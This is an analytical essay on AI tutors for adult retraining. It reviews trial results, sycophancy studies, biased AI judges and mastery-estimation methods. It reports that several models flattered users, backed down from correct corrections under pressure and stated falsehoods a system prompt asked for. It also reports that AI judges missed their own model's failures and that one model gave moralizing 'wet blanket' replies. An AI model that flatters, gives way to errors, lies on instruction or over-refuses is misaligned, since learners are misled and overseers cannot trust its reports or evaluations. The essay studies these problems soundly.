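The longest trial of an LLM tutor had disappointing results, mainly because students hardly talked to it. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In randomly chosen grades at each school, students who were behind in math practiced on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, where they could use its LLM tutor, Khanmigo. Those in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

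Offering students the program raised scores on the district's standard math test by about 0.06 SD per school year, and 0.08 in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organization's founder, prefers 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Khan Academy had no role in designing or running the trial. The higher figure is relevant to a school that can keep students in the program, but it assumes that students who left the remedial lessons kept no benefit from them, and it is too high if they kept any.

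Khanmigo may have contributed very little to the result, because practice without AI could explain all of it. Students practiced for about 30 minutes a week, and Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. In other research on Khan Academy without AI, the estimated gain was 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently.

Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but on about two thirds of practice days, the typical student didn't write to it at all. The typical student wrote to it in only 17 percent of sessions with a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages were bare answers to its questions or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students didn't use it noticeably more.

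Younger children used another AI tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of a reading tutor in two US school districts. Nearly half of the children assigned to work with it on their own never used it, despite having time set aside. Average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, compared with the 30 the provider recommended. Adding a human helper to encourage the children, but not teach them, raised use by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising given so little practice.

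Supervision has worked much better elsewhere. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) found that organized support in India raised the use of Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and that math scores rose by almost half an SD in 31 weeks. Students practiced for about 21 additional hours, so the gain per hour was roughly three times as large as in Tennessee. The comparison is rough because the tests and students were different, but it suggests that gains depend on more than minutes of use, and that good supervision may also improve what students do with the time.

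Nearly half of the learners at Per Scholas never logged in to their AI tutor, although adults with a strong reason to learn might be expected to use one more. These learners could also turn to instructors, classmates and tools they already knew. Someone who studies alone has fewer alternatives, so she may use the tutor more, but she also has nobody to notice when she stops.

### From an hour's practice to a long course

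The table lists the main trials from shortest to longest. Learners took all of the tests without assistance, except possibly in the Tennessee trial, where the source describes only a standard district test.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | When tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues (first experiment) | About 4 minutes of practice | Practicing alone | Same day and next day | 0.38 SD, then 0.41 SD |
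| Kumar and colleagues | Three 4-minute chats | No feedback | Same session | 0.46 to 0.59 SD on three good habits |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | 35 minutes | Studying without AI | Same day and a week later | 0.27 SD both times |
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson | Active-learning class | Same day | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Chung and colleagues | 5 months | Same chatbot, fixed order | End of course | 0.15 SD |
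| Oreopoulos and Low | 2 school years | Usual remedial lessons | End of each term | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |

The longer trials found smaller gains, but the benefit doesn't necessarily wear off. A test given minutes after a short lesson covers only that lesson, while a general math test covers years of schooling, so the same amount of learning raises the general test score less. The Taipei trial compared two versions of an AI tutor, so it didn't measure what the chatbot added. The Tennessee trial mostly shows what happens when students ignore the chatbot. Neither trial measured what an adult would gain from actually using a good LLM tutor for months.

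There is even an argument that short trials understate the benefit. Suppose an exam covers ten topics, that scores on each topic have an SD of 10 points, and that scores on any two topics have a correlation of 0.5. If a tutor adds 2.7 points on every topic, the gain is 0.27 SD on each topic separately. It is also 2.7 points on the average of all ten, but people's averages are less spread out than their scores on a single topic, with an SD of only about 7.4 points. The gain on the whole exam is therefore

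2.7 ÷ 7.4 = 0.36 SD.

This calculation assumes that the clerk uses the tutor as well in the fortieth week as in the first half hour, and remembers each topic until the exam. The evidence on use makes the first assumption doubtful. Few trials test people even a week later, so there is little evidence about the second. In the studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, evidence that skills last or carry over to new problems was especially limited. Long trials are also rare. Chung and colleagues report that, of the 44 studies in an earlier meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effect on learning, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical group had about 36 students.

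Applying results from students to adults may be less of a problem than applying results from an hour-long trial to a year of retraining. Participants in the first cover-letter experiment were aged 18 to 82, and the AI tool's benefit did not detectably vary with age, education or starting skill. That is reassuring for older learners, although most participants had college degrees and all had chosen to take part in an online study.

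Overall, the trials support using tutors that do more than answer questions. Such tutors can show good examples when an example reveals the skill, comment on work the learner has already attempted, or choose exercises of the right difficulty. The trials also support courses in which someone makes sure that people practice. Adding a chatbot alone has a much less reliable effect, even if it refuses to give answers. Adak and colleagues also cite an LLM tutor that people found more engaging than reading but that gave no significant short-term learning advantage.

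A reasonable guess is that a well-designed tutor that people actually use would raise scores on an unassisted exam at the end of a long course by 0.1 to 0.2 SD, though the true figure could be well outside this range. With the invented A+ scores used earlier, a gain of 0.15 SD would raise the pass rate from about 38 to about 44 percent. That would be well worthwhile for a tool that costs little per learner. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Tennessee program at about $15 per student per year.

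It is much less clear whether such a tutor would get the clerk ready for the exam sooner. The Harvard students finished their lesson early and the cover-letter writers saved a few minutes, but the Middlebury students spent the same time with or without AI, and the Taipei students practiced for about twice as long. None of these trials measured how long each group took to reach a fixed standard. A company wanting to advertise faster retraining could run that trial fairly cheaply by letting learners take an independent, unassisted exam every two weeks until they passed.

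## Feedback that pleases instead of correcting

Beginners have trouble noticing when an AI tutor's feedback is too generous. If the tutor tells the payroll clerk that her wrong diagnosis is basically right, she will probably feel encouraged and move on, because she doesn't yet know enough about networks to object. Preference training can produce sycophantic feedback because people like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with them.

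### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed because OpenAI made so many changes at once.

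It is easy to see how ratings could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer scores each reply as

(1 − w) × accuracy grade + w × chance of a thumbs-up,

where w is the weight on users' ratings. To take invented numbers, a clear correction has an accuracy grade of 1 and a 60 percent chance of a thumbs-up. A vaguer reply that half agrees with the learner has a grade of 0.8 and a 90 percent chance. If w is 0.2, the correction wins by 0.92 to 0.82. If w is 0.5, the vaguer reply wins by 0.85 to 0.80. The accuracy grade matters too. If the grader mistakes vagueness for tact and gives the vaguer reply 0.95, that reply wins by 0.94 to 0.92 even when w is only 0.2.

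OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The update generally did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. In its first statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

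A tutoring company could easily repeat this mistake if it chose between two versions of its product by asking learners which they prefer. The clerk would give a reply a thumbs-up seconds after reading it, weeks before she learned from an exam whether it was any good.

A tutor can please the learner instead of correcting her in several ways, and they need different tests. It can endorse a wrong answer straight away, or correct her and then back down when she objects. It can give weak work too much praise or too high a mark. It can also say only true things but leave out bad news, such as that her plan for repairing a laptop would erase the customer's files. Omissions are the hardest to test for, because a grader has to know what the tutor should have mentioned, and there seems to be much less evidence about them.

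### Agreeing with a wrong guess

In an early study, *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Some prompts included a student's guess, such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. Mentioning a wrong answer lowered a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by about as much.

In 18.8 percent of cases, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, switched to an answer the student had mentioned, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate was 6.2 percent for the full GPT-4.1 and 4.4 percent for the older GPT-4o. So newer models don't always do this less, and a company that runs its tutor on a small model to save money may get one that does it much more often.

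This kind of sycophancy does the most harm to people who know the least. GPT-4.1-nano got 68 percent of questions right when the student suggested no answer. The largest shifts Arvin found would raise that to about 83 percent after a correct guess and lower it to about 53 percent after a wrong one. A student who guesses right 80 percent of the time would get correct answers from the model 77 percent of the time, but one who guesses right 30 percent of the time would get them only 62 percent of the time. However, the models had to reply with a single letter, and they might do better with room to reason.

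### Retreating from a correction

Kasneci and Kasneci built a test called EduFrameTrap to find out whether an AI tutor stands by a correction when a student pushes back. It covers 360 misconceptions, 60 each in math, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. One language model wrote them, and another checked that each was wrong at an introductory level. In every dialogue, a scripted student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student objects, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

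The student objects in one of three ways: she cites an advanced context in which her claim seems to hold, says that her notes agree with her, or begs the tutor not to make her feel stupid. In the first case, a student who thinks that x² = 9 has only the solution x = 3 might bring up complex analysis, where mathematicians sometimes choose a single root. Her opening statement also varies in confidence, from "maybe I'm wrong" to "I think" to "I'm pretty sure," so each misconception appears in nine versions.

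Kasneci and Kasneci used 108 of the misconceptions to refine the test and reported results for the other 252. GPT-5.2 gave way in 14.2 percent of dialogues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.0 percent, but the two models had different weaknesses.

| How the student objects | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeals to her notes | 16.8% | 15.3% |
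| Asks the tutor to spare her feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The margins of error are two to three points, so the models clearly differ in the first and last rows but not in the middle one.

The student's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2, but Claude gave way to an advanced context in 27 percent of dialogues when the student sounded hesitant and in only 12 to 14 percent otherwise. The reason is unclear, but its training may have made it more encouraging toward people who sound unsure, which would be a problem for a 50-year-old who hasn't studied for decades.

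Results also varied by subject. In computer science, the subject closest to the clerk's, each model gave in to pleas about the student's feelings in 25 of 126 dialogues, about 20 percent. Claude hardly ever did so in physics or biology.

The design has two weaknesses. Kasneci and Kasneci did not score the tutor's first reply or include a version in which the student asks again without pressure, so some of the 14 percent may be mistakes the models would have made anyway. The student is also always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. But real tutors make mistakes. If the clerk's tutor gives 434 as the port for encrypted web traffic and her notes have 443, it should accept the correction.

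### "My notes say I'm right"

Suppose the clerk again blames the DNS server for a PC's 169.254 address, and the tutor explains that the PC has probably failed to reach a DHCP server. She replies, "But my notes say I'm right, and I took them from the course video."

A tutor that gives way might say, "Good point, and it's great that you keep such careful notes! DNS problems can certainly stop a PC getting online, so for your course, go with what you've written." The statement about DNS is true, and the tutor never says outright that a 169.254 address means a DNS fault. But the clerk will reasonably conclude that she was right and check the wrong server the next time she sees this address.

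A kind but correct reply might be, "It's easy to end up with that in your notes, because the two faults look much the same to the user. This one is DHCP, though. If only DNS had failed, the PC would still have its normal address. Does that line in your notes mention 169.254, or is it about a PC that can't open websites?"

This reply lets her save face without changing the answer. It also gives her a reason she can check by entering a wrong DNS server on a working PC and seeing that the PC keeps its address. The question at the end is useful because her notes may be accurate about a different fault.

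In one EduFrameTrap dialogue, a student claimed that a minimum wage never causes unemployment. GPT-5.2 corrected this, but when the student cited class notes, it replied that the notes were correct for that course. One AI judge accepted this reply as sensible respect for the instructor, and another called it sycophancy.

### AI judges that miss it

EduFrameTrap used the same two models as tutors and judges. The judges disagreed about 530 of the 4,529 replies, or 11.7 percent. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 themselves and decided that 520 were sycophantic.

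The GPT judge flagged none of GPT-5.2's replies, although the final labels count 322 of them as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci think this is mainly because the judge was lenient in general, since it also missed most of Claude's failures. But their detailed results suggest that it was more lenient toward replies from its own model. In the computer science dialogues where the student asked the tutor to spare her feelings, each tutor failed 25 times. The judges disagreed about 25 of GPT's replies and only two of Claude's, so the GPT judge apparently caught nearly all of Claude's failures and none of GPT's. Claude's failures may have been more blatant. Still, a company that used GPT-5.2 as both tutor and judge would have found no sycophantic replies.

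The judges could also be wrong when they agreed. In a random sample of 98 usable cases in which they agreed, the reviewers found ten sycophantic replies that both judges had passed. The same share of all 3,999 agreed cases would add about 400 failures and raise the overall failure rate from 14 percent to about 23 percent. Because the sample is small, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 30 percent.

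The human review could also have pushed the rate up. Kasneci and Kasneci had an argument to support, and they settled the labels by discussion, so there is no measure of how often independent reviewers would agree with them. A stricter or looser definition of tact could change the 14 percent figure considerably.

The same blind spot would affect training if a developer used such a judge to grade a tutor's practice replies.

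### Marks and written comments

The evidence that AI models inflate marks is mixed. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. On average, the models' marks were roughly one to four points out of 100 lower than the staff's. But the models bunched their marks around 60. They marked work that staff had placed below 50 an average of 11.6 points higher than the staff did, and first-class work (70 or above) an average of 11.9 points lower.

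A weak student whose work deserved a 45 would typically learn that it was mediocre, when she needed to know that it was bad. For her the effect is similar to flattery, though the feedback doesn't flatter students in general.

Some of this error would appear even with human markers. They often disagree, so work that one of them places near the bottom will usually get a somewhat higher mark from another. Suppose marks average 63 and two human markers' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7. A piece that the first marker gives 45, or 18 points below average, would get an average of

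63 − 0.7 × 18 = 50.4

from the second. That is 5.4 points more without any flattery, so disagreement of this kind could explain nearly half of the 11.6 points.

The remaining error is hard to remove. When Corsi and colleagues told the models not to bunch their marks, none improved and Claude became slightly less accurate. A second opinion from another model doesn't help much either, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent.

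An AI tutor may also have to mark the clerk's work in the middle of a long conversation with her. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT and Grok grade 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course. When the models graded with a continuous chat history, their standards drifted away from those of human experts. Such drift does not necessarily make the grading more generous. A developer could probably avoid it easily by having the model mark each piece in a new conversation.

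There is less evidence about praise in written comments. *MAGIC* (2025), a study of AI essay scoring, also found marks bunched near the middle, with some inflation. The AI judge that compared written feedback tended to pick AI comments over human ones, and its choices agreed only slightly with people's. This evidence is weak because people labeled only 12 pairs of comments on each of five criteria, but it is another reason not to let an AI judge alone decide which feedback is good.

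### Newer models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer the newest models, and developers have learned to reduce sycophancy through training. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. It wrote artificial training examples based on the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic. The rate in relationship conversations then halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and it fell in other areas too. A tutoring company could similarly train its tutor on dialogues in which learners push back.

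Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), which presents the company's own tests of the model, reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

Progress has not been steady, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeyed when its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) told it to say something it knew was false, provided it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A well-meaning tutoring company might, for example, instruct the model to assure every learner that she is making good progress.

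It is hard to tell from these documents how a model would behave as a tutor. Much of the evidence comes from an automated audit, which for Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 sessions. In each session, one AI model puts the new model in a simulated situation, and another acts as judge and scores how the new model behaves. According to Anthropic, the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and the audit may miss problems that only appear in very long conversations. A retraining course could involve months of conversation. The judge was an earlier Claude model, and the EduFrameTrap results are a reason to be wary of judges from the same family as the model they score.

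### Quality or safety

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that sycophantic tutoring is a safety problem because learners trust tutors and rarely check what they say, so a tutor that routinely backs away from corrections could leave people with lasting misconceptions. They are responding to the view that better prompts and product design can deal with the problem, that existing tests of factual accuracy are enough, and that calling it a safety issue dilutes the term.

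Accuracy tests are not enough. In the minimum wage dialogue, GPT-5.2 gave the standard answer first and abandoned it only when the student objected, so asking each question once would not have revealed the problem.

Calling sycophancy a safety problem can also affect what a company does. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had safety tests that could stop a release, but its checks on a model's general behavior were less formal. After withdrawing the update, it said it would consider blocking launches over behavior problems too. If the safety label leads someone to test for sycophancy before learners use a product, that is a decent reason to use the label.

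But nobody has shown that sycophantic tutoring harms later learning, and Kasneci and Kasneci say their own results don't establish it. The clerk might discover her mistake in the next exercise or on a practice exam. The Middlebury students allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT learned more on average than those without it, so any sycophancy they met did not cancel out the benefit. An average gain could still hide harm to people who started with a misconception, because a test of general knowledge may not cover it. A trial could check this by giving learners tutors that differ only in whether they back down, then testing the learners a week later on the same misconceptions.

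### When an instructor should win

A tutor should sometimes defer to an instructor. If the clerk's course teaches troubleshooting steps in a different order from the one the tutor would use, the tutor should normally follow the course. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a reply as a failure only if the tutor endorses or blurs a misconception it should have corrected. By that standard, a tutor can adopt an instructor's terms and methods, but it fails if it agrees that a 169.254 address means a DNS fault.

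Some cases are not clear-cut. When an exam lags behind current practice, the most helpful reply gives both answers and says which one the exam probably counts as correct. The final label also makes the minimum wage dialogue look simpler than it is. Claude's reply, which passed, conceded that some studies support the notes, although the student's claim that a minimum wage never causes unemployment was too strong. The AI judges disagreed more often about economics than about any other subject, and some of the failures there may be reasonable differences of opinion about how a tutor should handle a contested question.

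### Softening a correction

The best argument for gentle feedback is that blunt correction could drive adults away. The clerk studies voluntarily, after work, and soon after losing a job. If the tutor makes her feel stupid, she may stop opening it. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that strong correction can make some learners less persistent, and cite research in which feedback sometimes made performance worse. Low use is already one of the main reasons AI tutors achieve less than they could.

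Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blunt tutor corrects ten misconceptions for each learner who stays, and 60 out of 100 stay. A softer tutor corrects only eight per learner, but 90 stay. The softer tutor corrects 720 misconceptions in total and the blunt one 600. If those were the only options, a company would have a good case for choosing the softer tutor, even though it would leave each learner who stays with two more misconceptions.

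But a tutor can usually soften its tone without changing its answer. In another EduFrameTrap dialogue, a student who had misunderstood why cells need oxygen said he already felt dumb and asked the tutor to confirm that he was basically right. Claude apologized for being too blunt, told him the confusion was very common, and then corrected it. GPT-5.2 also apologized, but told him he was right in a general sense.

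Training a model not to flatter may also make it colder. Claude Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic but gave more discouraging replies. One model is not much evidence, but a developer who measures only sycophancy would not notice this side effect if it occurred.

A tutor can also wait to correct a small slip until the clerk has finished the exercise, or suggest a check that will lead her to find the error herself. Or it can correct someone else instead, as the tutor at Per Scholas does with its animated fellow student.

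## How a tutor can overstate what a learner has mastered

A mastery estimate that is too high misleads the payroll clerk about a whole skill, rather than a single answer as flattering feedback does, and she may take an exam or go to an interview before she is ready. The estimate can be too high even if everything the tutor tells her about networks is true, because it depends on assumptions about how she arrived at her correct answers.

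### Three correct answers

The classic way to estimate mastery is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994) set out in *Knowledge tracing*. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an introduction to the method, it is still the most widely used algorithm of its kind. It assumes that the learner either has a skill or lacks it, and keeps a running probability, L, that she has it. The calculation needs four numbers, which developers usually estimate from the records of earlier learners:

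- the prior, which is the value of L before the first question
- the slip rate (S), the chance that someone with the skill gets a question wrong anyway
- the guess rate (G), the chance that someone without the skill gets it right
- the learning rate (T), the chance that someone without the skill picks it up from one question and the feedback on it.

After a correct answer, the program changes L to

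L(1 − S) ÷ [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G].

The top line is the chance that she has the skill and answers correctly, and the bottom line is the chance of a correct answer from anyone. After a wrong answer, the program changes L to

LS ÷ [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)].

In both cases it then adds the chance that she has just learned the skill:

new L = L + (1 − L)T.

Suppose the skill is diagnosing address faults like the 169.254 one, with a prior of 0.3, a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the clerk gets the first question right, L becomes 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.69. A second correct answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. The usual threshold is 0.95, so the tutor would mark the skill as mastered after three correct answers. If she got the fourth question wrong, L would fall to 0.89, and one more correct answer would take it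 back above the threshold.

Suppose the tutor gave her a hint before each answer, such as that the service she wants begins with "DHC". With such hints, someone who lacks the skill might be right 60 percent of the time, which makes G 0.6. The same three answers would then raise L to only 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72, and she would need seven correct answers in a row to pass 0.95. A program that still uses a guess rate of 0.2 will calculate 0.98 after three answers, when the estimate should be 0.72. Someone who lacks the skill, and learns nothing along the way, has a 22 percent chance of getting three in a row with hints, compared with less than 1 percent without them.

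A mastery estimate is also not quite a predicted test score, because skilled people slip and unskilled people guess. An estimate of 0.98 predicts that she will get

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.89

of similar questions right without help, while an estimate of 0.72 predicts 0.70. So the clerk would expect to miss about one question in nine on an unassisted test, and would really miss about three in ten.

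*KT Learning Lab 1* explains that older tutoring systems usually count only the first attempt at each question and treat a request for help as a wrong answer. This underrates a learner who asks for a hint she didn't need, but it stops hints from inflating the estimate of her mastery. The method is harder to apply to an LLM tutor, because the tutor gives much of its help without being asked. If it follows a wrong answer with an easier question that gives away half the solution, the program has no hint request to record.

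### Why careful estimates still run high

Even without hints, mastery estimates can be too high. In a study described in *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000), 25 students used a programming tutor until its mastery estimate for every skill was 0.95 or above. The model predicted average scores of 94, 89 and 86 percent on three tests, but the students averaged 88, 81 and 81 percent.

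These errors are fairly small, and the extra practice clearly helped. Of the students who practiced to the threshold, 56 percent scored at least 90 percent, compared with 24 percent of those who did only the required problems. But all three errors were in the same direction, and the researchers wanted to know why.

Some students who scored lower on the test than the tutor's model predicted had probably learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. The tutor displayed a bar for each skill, for example, so a student could pick whichever command the tutor had not yet ticked off. The less a student knew about the underlying facts, the more the model overestimated the student's score (a correlation of −0.63). Lack of effort seemed an unlikely cause, because the students who fell short spent longer on the test than the others did. Forgetting didn't explain the gap either, since the model was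 no further off on material that students had practiced earlier.

A later experiment supports this explanation. One group of students used the standard tutor, and another used a version with extra feedback on what the commands and data structures meant. Both groups needed about 39 problems to reach the threshold, so the model's estimates showed no difference between them. On the test, the group with extra feedback scored 96 percent and the other group scored 86 percent.

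The clerk could easily learn this kind of rule. If every question that mentions 169.254 has DHCP as its answer, she can get them all right by matching the number to the abbreviation. She would then not know what to do when a customer says only that "the internet is broken".

Repeating similar questions makes a tutor overstate mastery even more. Corbett and colleagues found that when an algebra problem asked for the same kind of calculation twice, students made fewer mistakes the second time, because they only had to repeat what they had just done, and then more again at the start of the next problem. The model gave a learning rate of 0.44 when the researchers fitted it to every question, but 0.22 when they used only the first question of each kind in a problem. A tutor that counted both questions would estimate that students were learning twice as fast as they were.

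A tutor's estimates can also be wrong because its list of skills is too coarse. The same algebra course treated writing a formula for the height of a moving object as one skill. Students' error rate fell over the first three problems, then jumped on the fourth, the first in which the object didn't start from the ground. They had been learning an easier skill than the one on the list. Adak and colleagues warn that such a list produces mastery estimates that are consistent with each other but wrong. If an A+ tutor has a single entry for "network addressing", it could mark the clerk as having mastered it after she answers questions about DNS and hardly any about DHCP.

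A fine-grained list of ticked skills can make the clerk look readier than she is, even when the tutor's estimate for each skill is correct. Suppose a scenario question needs five separate skills, and the tutor correctly estimates a 0.95 probability that she has each one. If the skills are independent, the chance that she has all five is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because people who have one skill are more likely to have the others.

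The standard model also assumes that people never forget. This does little harm over a few days, but retraining can take most of a year. Suppose the clerk reaches 0.98 on a skill and then doesn't use it for ten weeks, and that each week she has a 5 percent chance of losing it. By the exam, the probability that she still has it is

0.98 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.59,

but the tutor's record still reads 0.98.

This is easy to fix in principle. *StanBKT* (2026), a paper on how to fit the model, includes a forgetting rate as a fifth number. *pyBKT* (Badrinath, Wang and Pardos, 2021) cites research in which this one change made the old model about as accurate as a neural network on several datasets. An LLM tutor that keeps written notes about a learner needs something similar. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory, points out that a tutor will teach badly if it treats a skill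 as permanently mastered, or deletes a misconception from its notes without checking that the learner has corrected it.

### What an LLM infers from conversation

An LLM could in principle judge mastery better than a formula, because it can read what the learner writes. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of 1.7 million answers to school math problems, gives the example of a problem that asks how many batches 9 cups of chili powder will make if each batch needs ¾ of a cup. The answer is 12. A student who writes 27 has probably multiplied by 3 and ignored the rest of the fraction, while one who writes 1/12 has divided ¾ by 9. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing would record both answers only as wrong.

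An LLM may mistake fluent talk for understanding, or fill in reasoning that the learner never did. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested GPT-4.1 on 630 steps from chemistry problems that ten students had solved while thinking aloud. Before each step, GPT-4.1 estimated how likely the student was to get it right. The students succeeded about 36 percent of the time. GPT-4.1's estimates averaged 69 percent when it was given only the student's last remark, and 83 percent when it was also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

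Giving the model more information made it more overconfident. It was also bad at predicting which steps students would get right. Given one step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, it gave the higher probability to the right one only 53 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Borchers and colleagues suspect that LLMs were trained on too many polished solutions and too few confused ones.

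Part of the problem seems to be that GPT-4.1 was bad at producing probabilities. When it had to answer yes or no instead, it overestimated success by 6 points with little information and 20 points with more. The study also covered only ten students, used deliberately simple prompts, and tested a model far less capable than those now available. It is decent evidence against building a tutor that trusts a general model's estimate of how the learner is doing, but we can't infer much from it about how well a current model could do with training.

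Training a model to predict students' answers does seem to help. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, trained a small LLM to predict whether a student's next reply would be correct. In real chats between students and math tutors, it gave the higher probability to the correct reply 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 56 percent for older methods that used only the record of right and wrong answers. The trained model reached 77 percent on dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the student, so a company that tested its tutor only on simulated students would overestimate how accurately it predicts real students' answers.

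Huang and colleagues also separate the learner's ability from the difficulty of the question. Their model puts the chance of a correct reply at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))),

where a controls how much the gap matters. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50 percent. When a tutor makes a question easier, the chance goes up without any change in ability, so a correct answer to an easy question should count for less. This is a sensible correction for a tutor that keeps asking the clerk easy questions, although in these tests it improved the predictions by less than one point.

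Other results are more favorable to LLMs. In *Conversational Learning Diagnosis via Reasoning Multi-Turn Interactive Learning* (2026), GPT-4.1 made a structured diagnosis of each conversation and predicted the outcome better than the older methods on two sets of math dialogues. In one of those sets, though, GPT-3.5 again simulated the students.

Older methods of estimating mastery do better than LLMs when there is a long record of a learner's right and wrong answers. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, a neural network built for this purpose ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 83 percent of the time, and an LLM did worse even after nearly 200 hours of extra training. The LLM was least accurate early in a learner's record, when a tutor has the least other information about the learner, and its mastery estimates sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

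An LLM tutor may also fail to collect the evidence it needs. *TeachLM* (2025) found that most general models uncovered only 40 to 45 percent of the relevant facts about a student's background, such as goals and coding skills. *FoundationalASSIST* reports that LLMs are reasonably good at telling which of two questions is harder, but notably worse at telling which one better separates strong students from weak ones. A tutor with this weakness could ask the clerk many questions and learn little from her answers. Long courses add another difficulty. *RegulaTutor* (2026) notes that in recent tests, LLMs struggled to turn a long history into an accurate diagnosis. Its own system, which has the LLM interpret the learner's history in a separate step before teaching, improved diagnosis on average.

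It is probably best to have an LLM judge each answer and the help that came before it, and to have a formula keep the tally. The Taipei trial divided the work in a similar way.

### A rule of three in a row

Many learning platforms let a learner move on after a few correct answers in a row, without calculating probabilities. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested this kind of rule with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who spent one class period practicing math on a website. Half of them, chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before going on to the next exercise, while the others could move on more freely. The researchers also randomized who had an AI tutor and which of two topics each student practiced. About a week later, everyone took a short test on both topics.

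Among students without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who got three right in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points and added almost seven minutes to the time they spent on it. A week later, those with the rule did no better on the topic they had practiced than those without it.

If the rule had taught the skill to an extra 29 students in every hundred, scores a week later should have been visibly higher. If having the skill raises the chance of a correct answer at that point from 30 to 70 percent, the average score on that question would have risen by more than 11 points, which is a lot in a trial of this size. Most of the extra streaks must have come from something other than lasting skill.

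Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest persistence, familiar questions and lucky guesses as explanations, but say their data can't separate them. Persistence alone could greatly raise a student's chance of passing. Someone who gets each question right half the time has a 12.5 percent chance of getting the first three right, but a 51 percent chance of getting three in a row somewhere in the first ten. Under a three-in-a-row rule, a student who keeps going will pass eventually. The students' results fit this explanation, since the rule led them to do 4.6 more questions on average but get only 1.2 more right.

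The rule may still be useful with a good tutor. Among students who had to get three in a row, those with the AI tutor scored about three points higher a week later on the question from the first exercise. This gain is only marginally significant, but it is about as large as the benefit of practicing the topic at all. The AI tutor took students through their mistakes step by step instead of giving direct answers, so they completed fewer questions. A vendor that measured progress by questions completed would have concluded that the tutor was holding students back.

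### The learner's own judgement

The clerk may not notice that she isn't ready, because she is judging from much the same evidence as the tutor: a run of correct answers she gave while help was available. Inflated praise or a row of ticks on the screen can make her even more confident.

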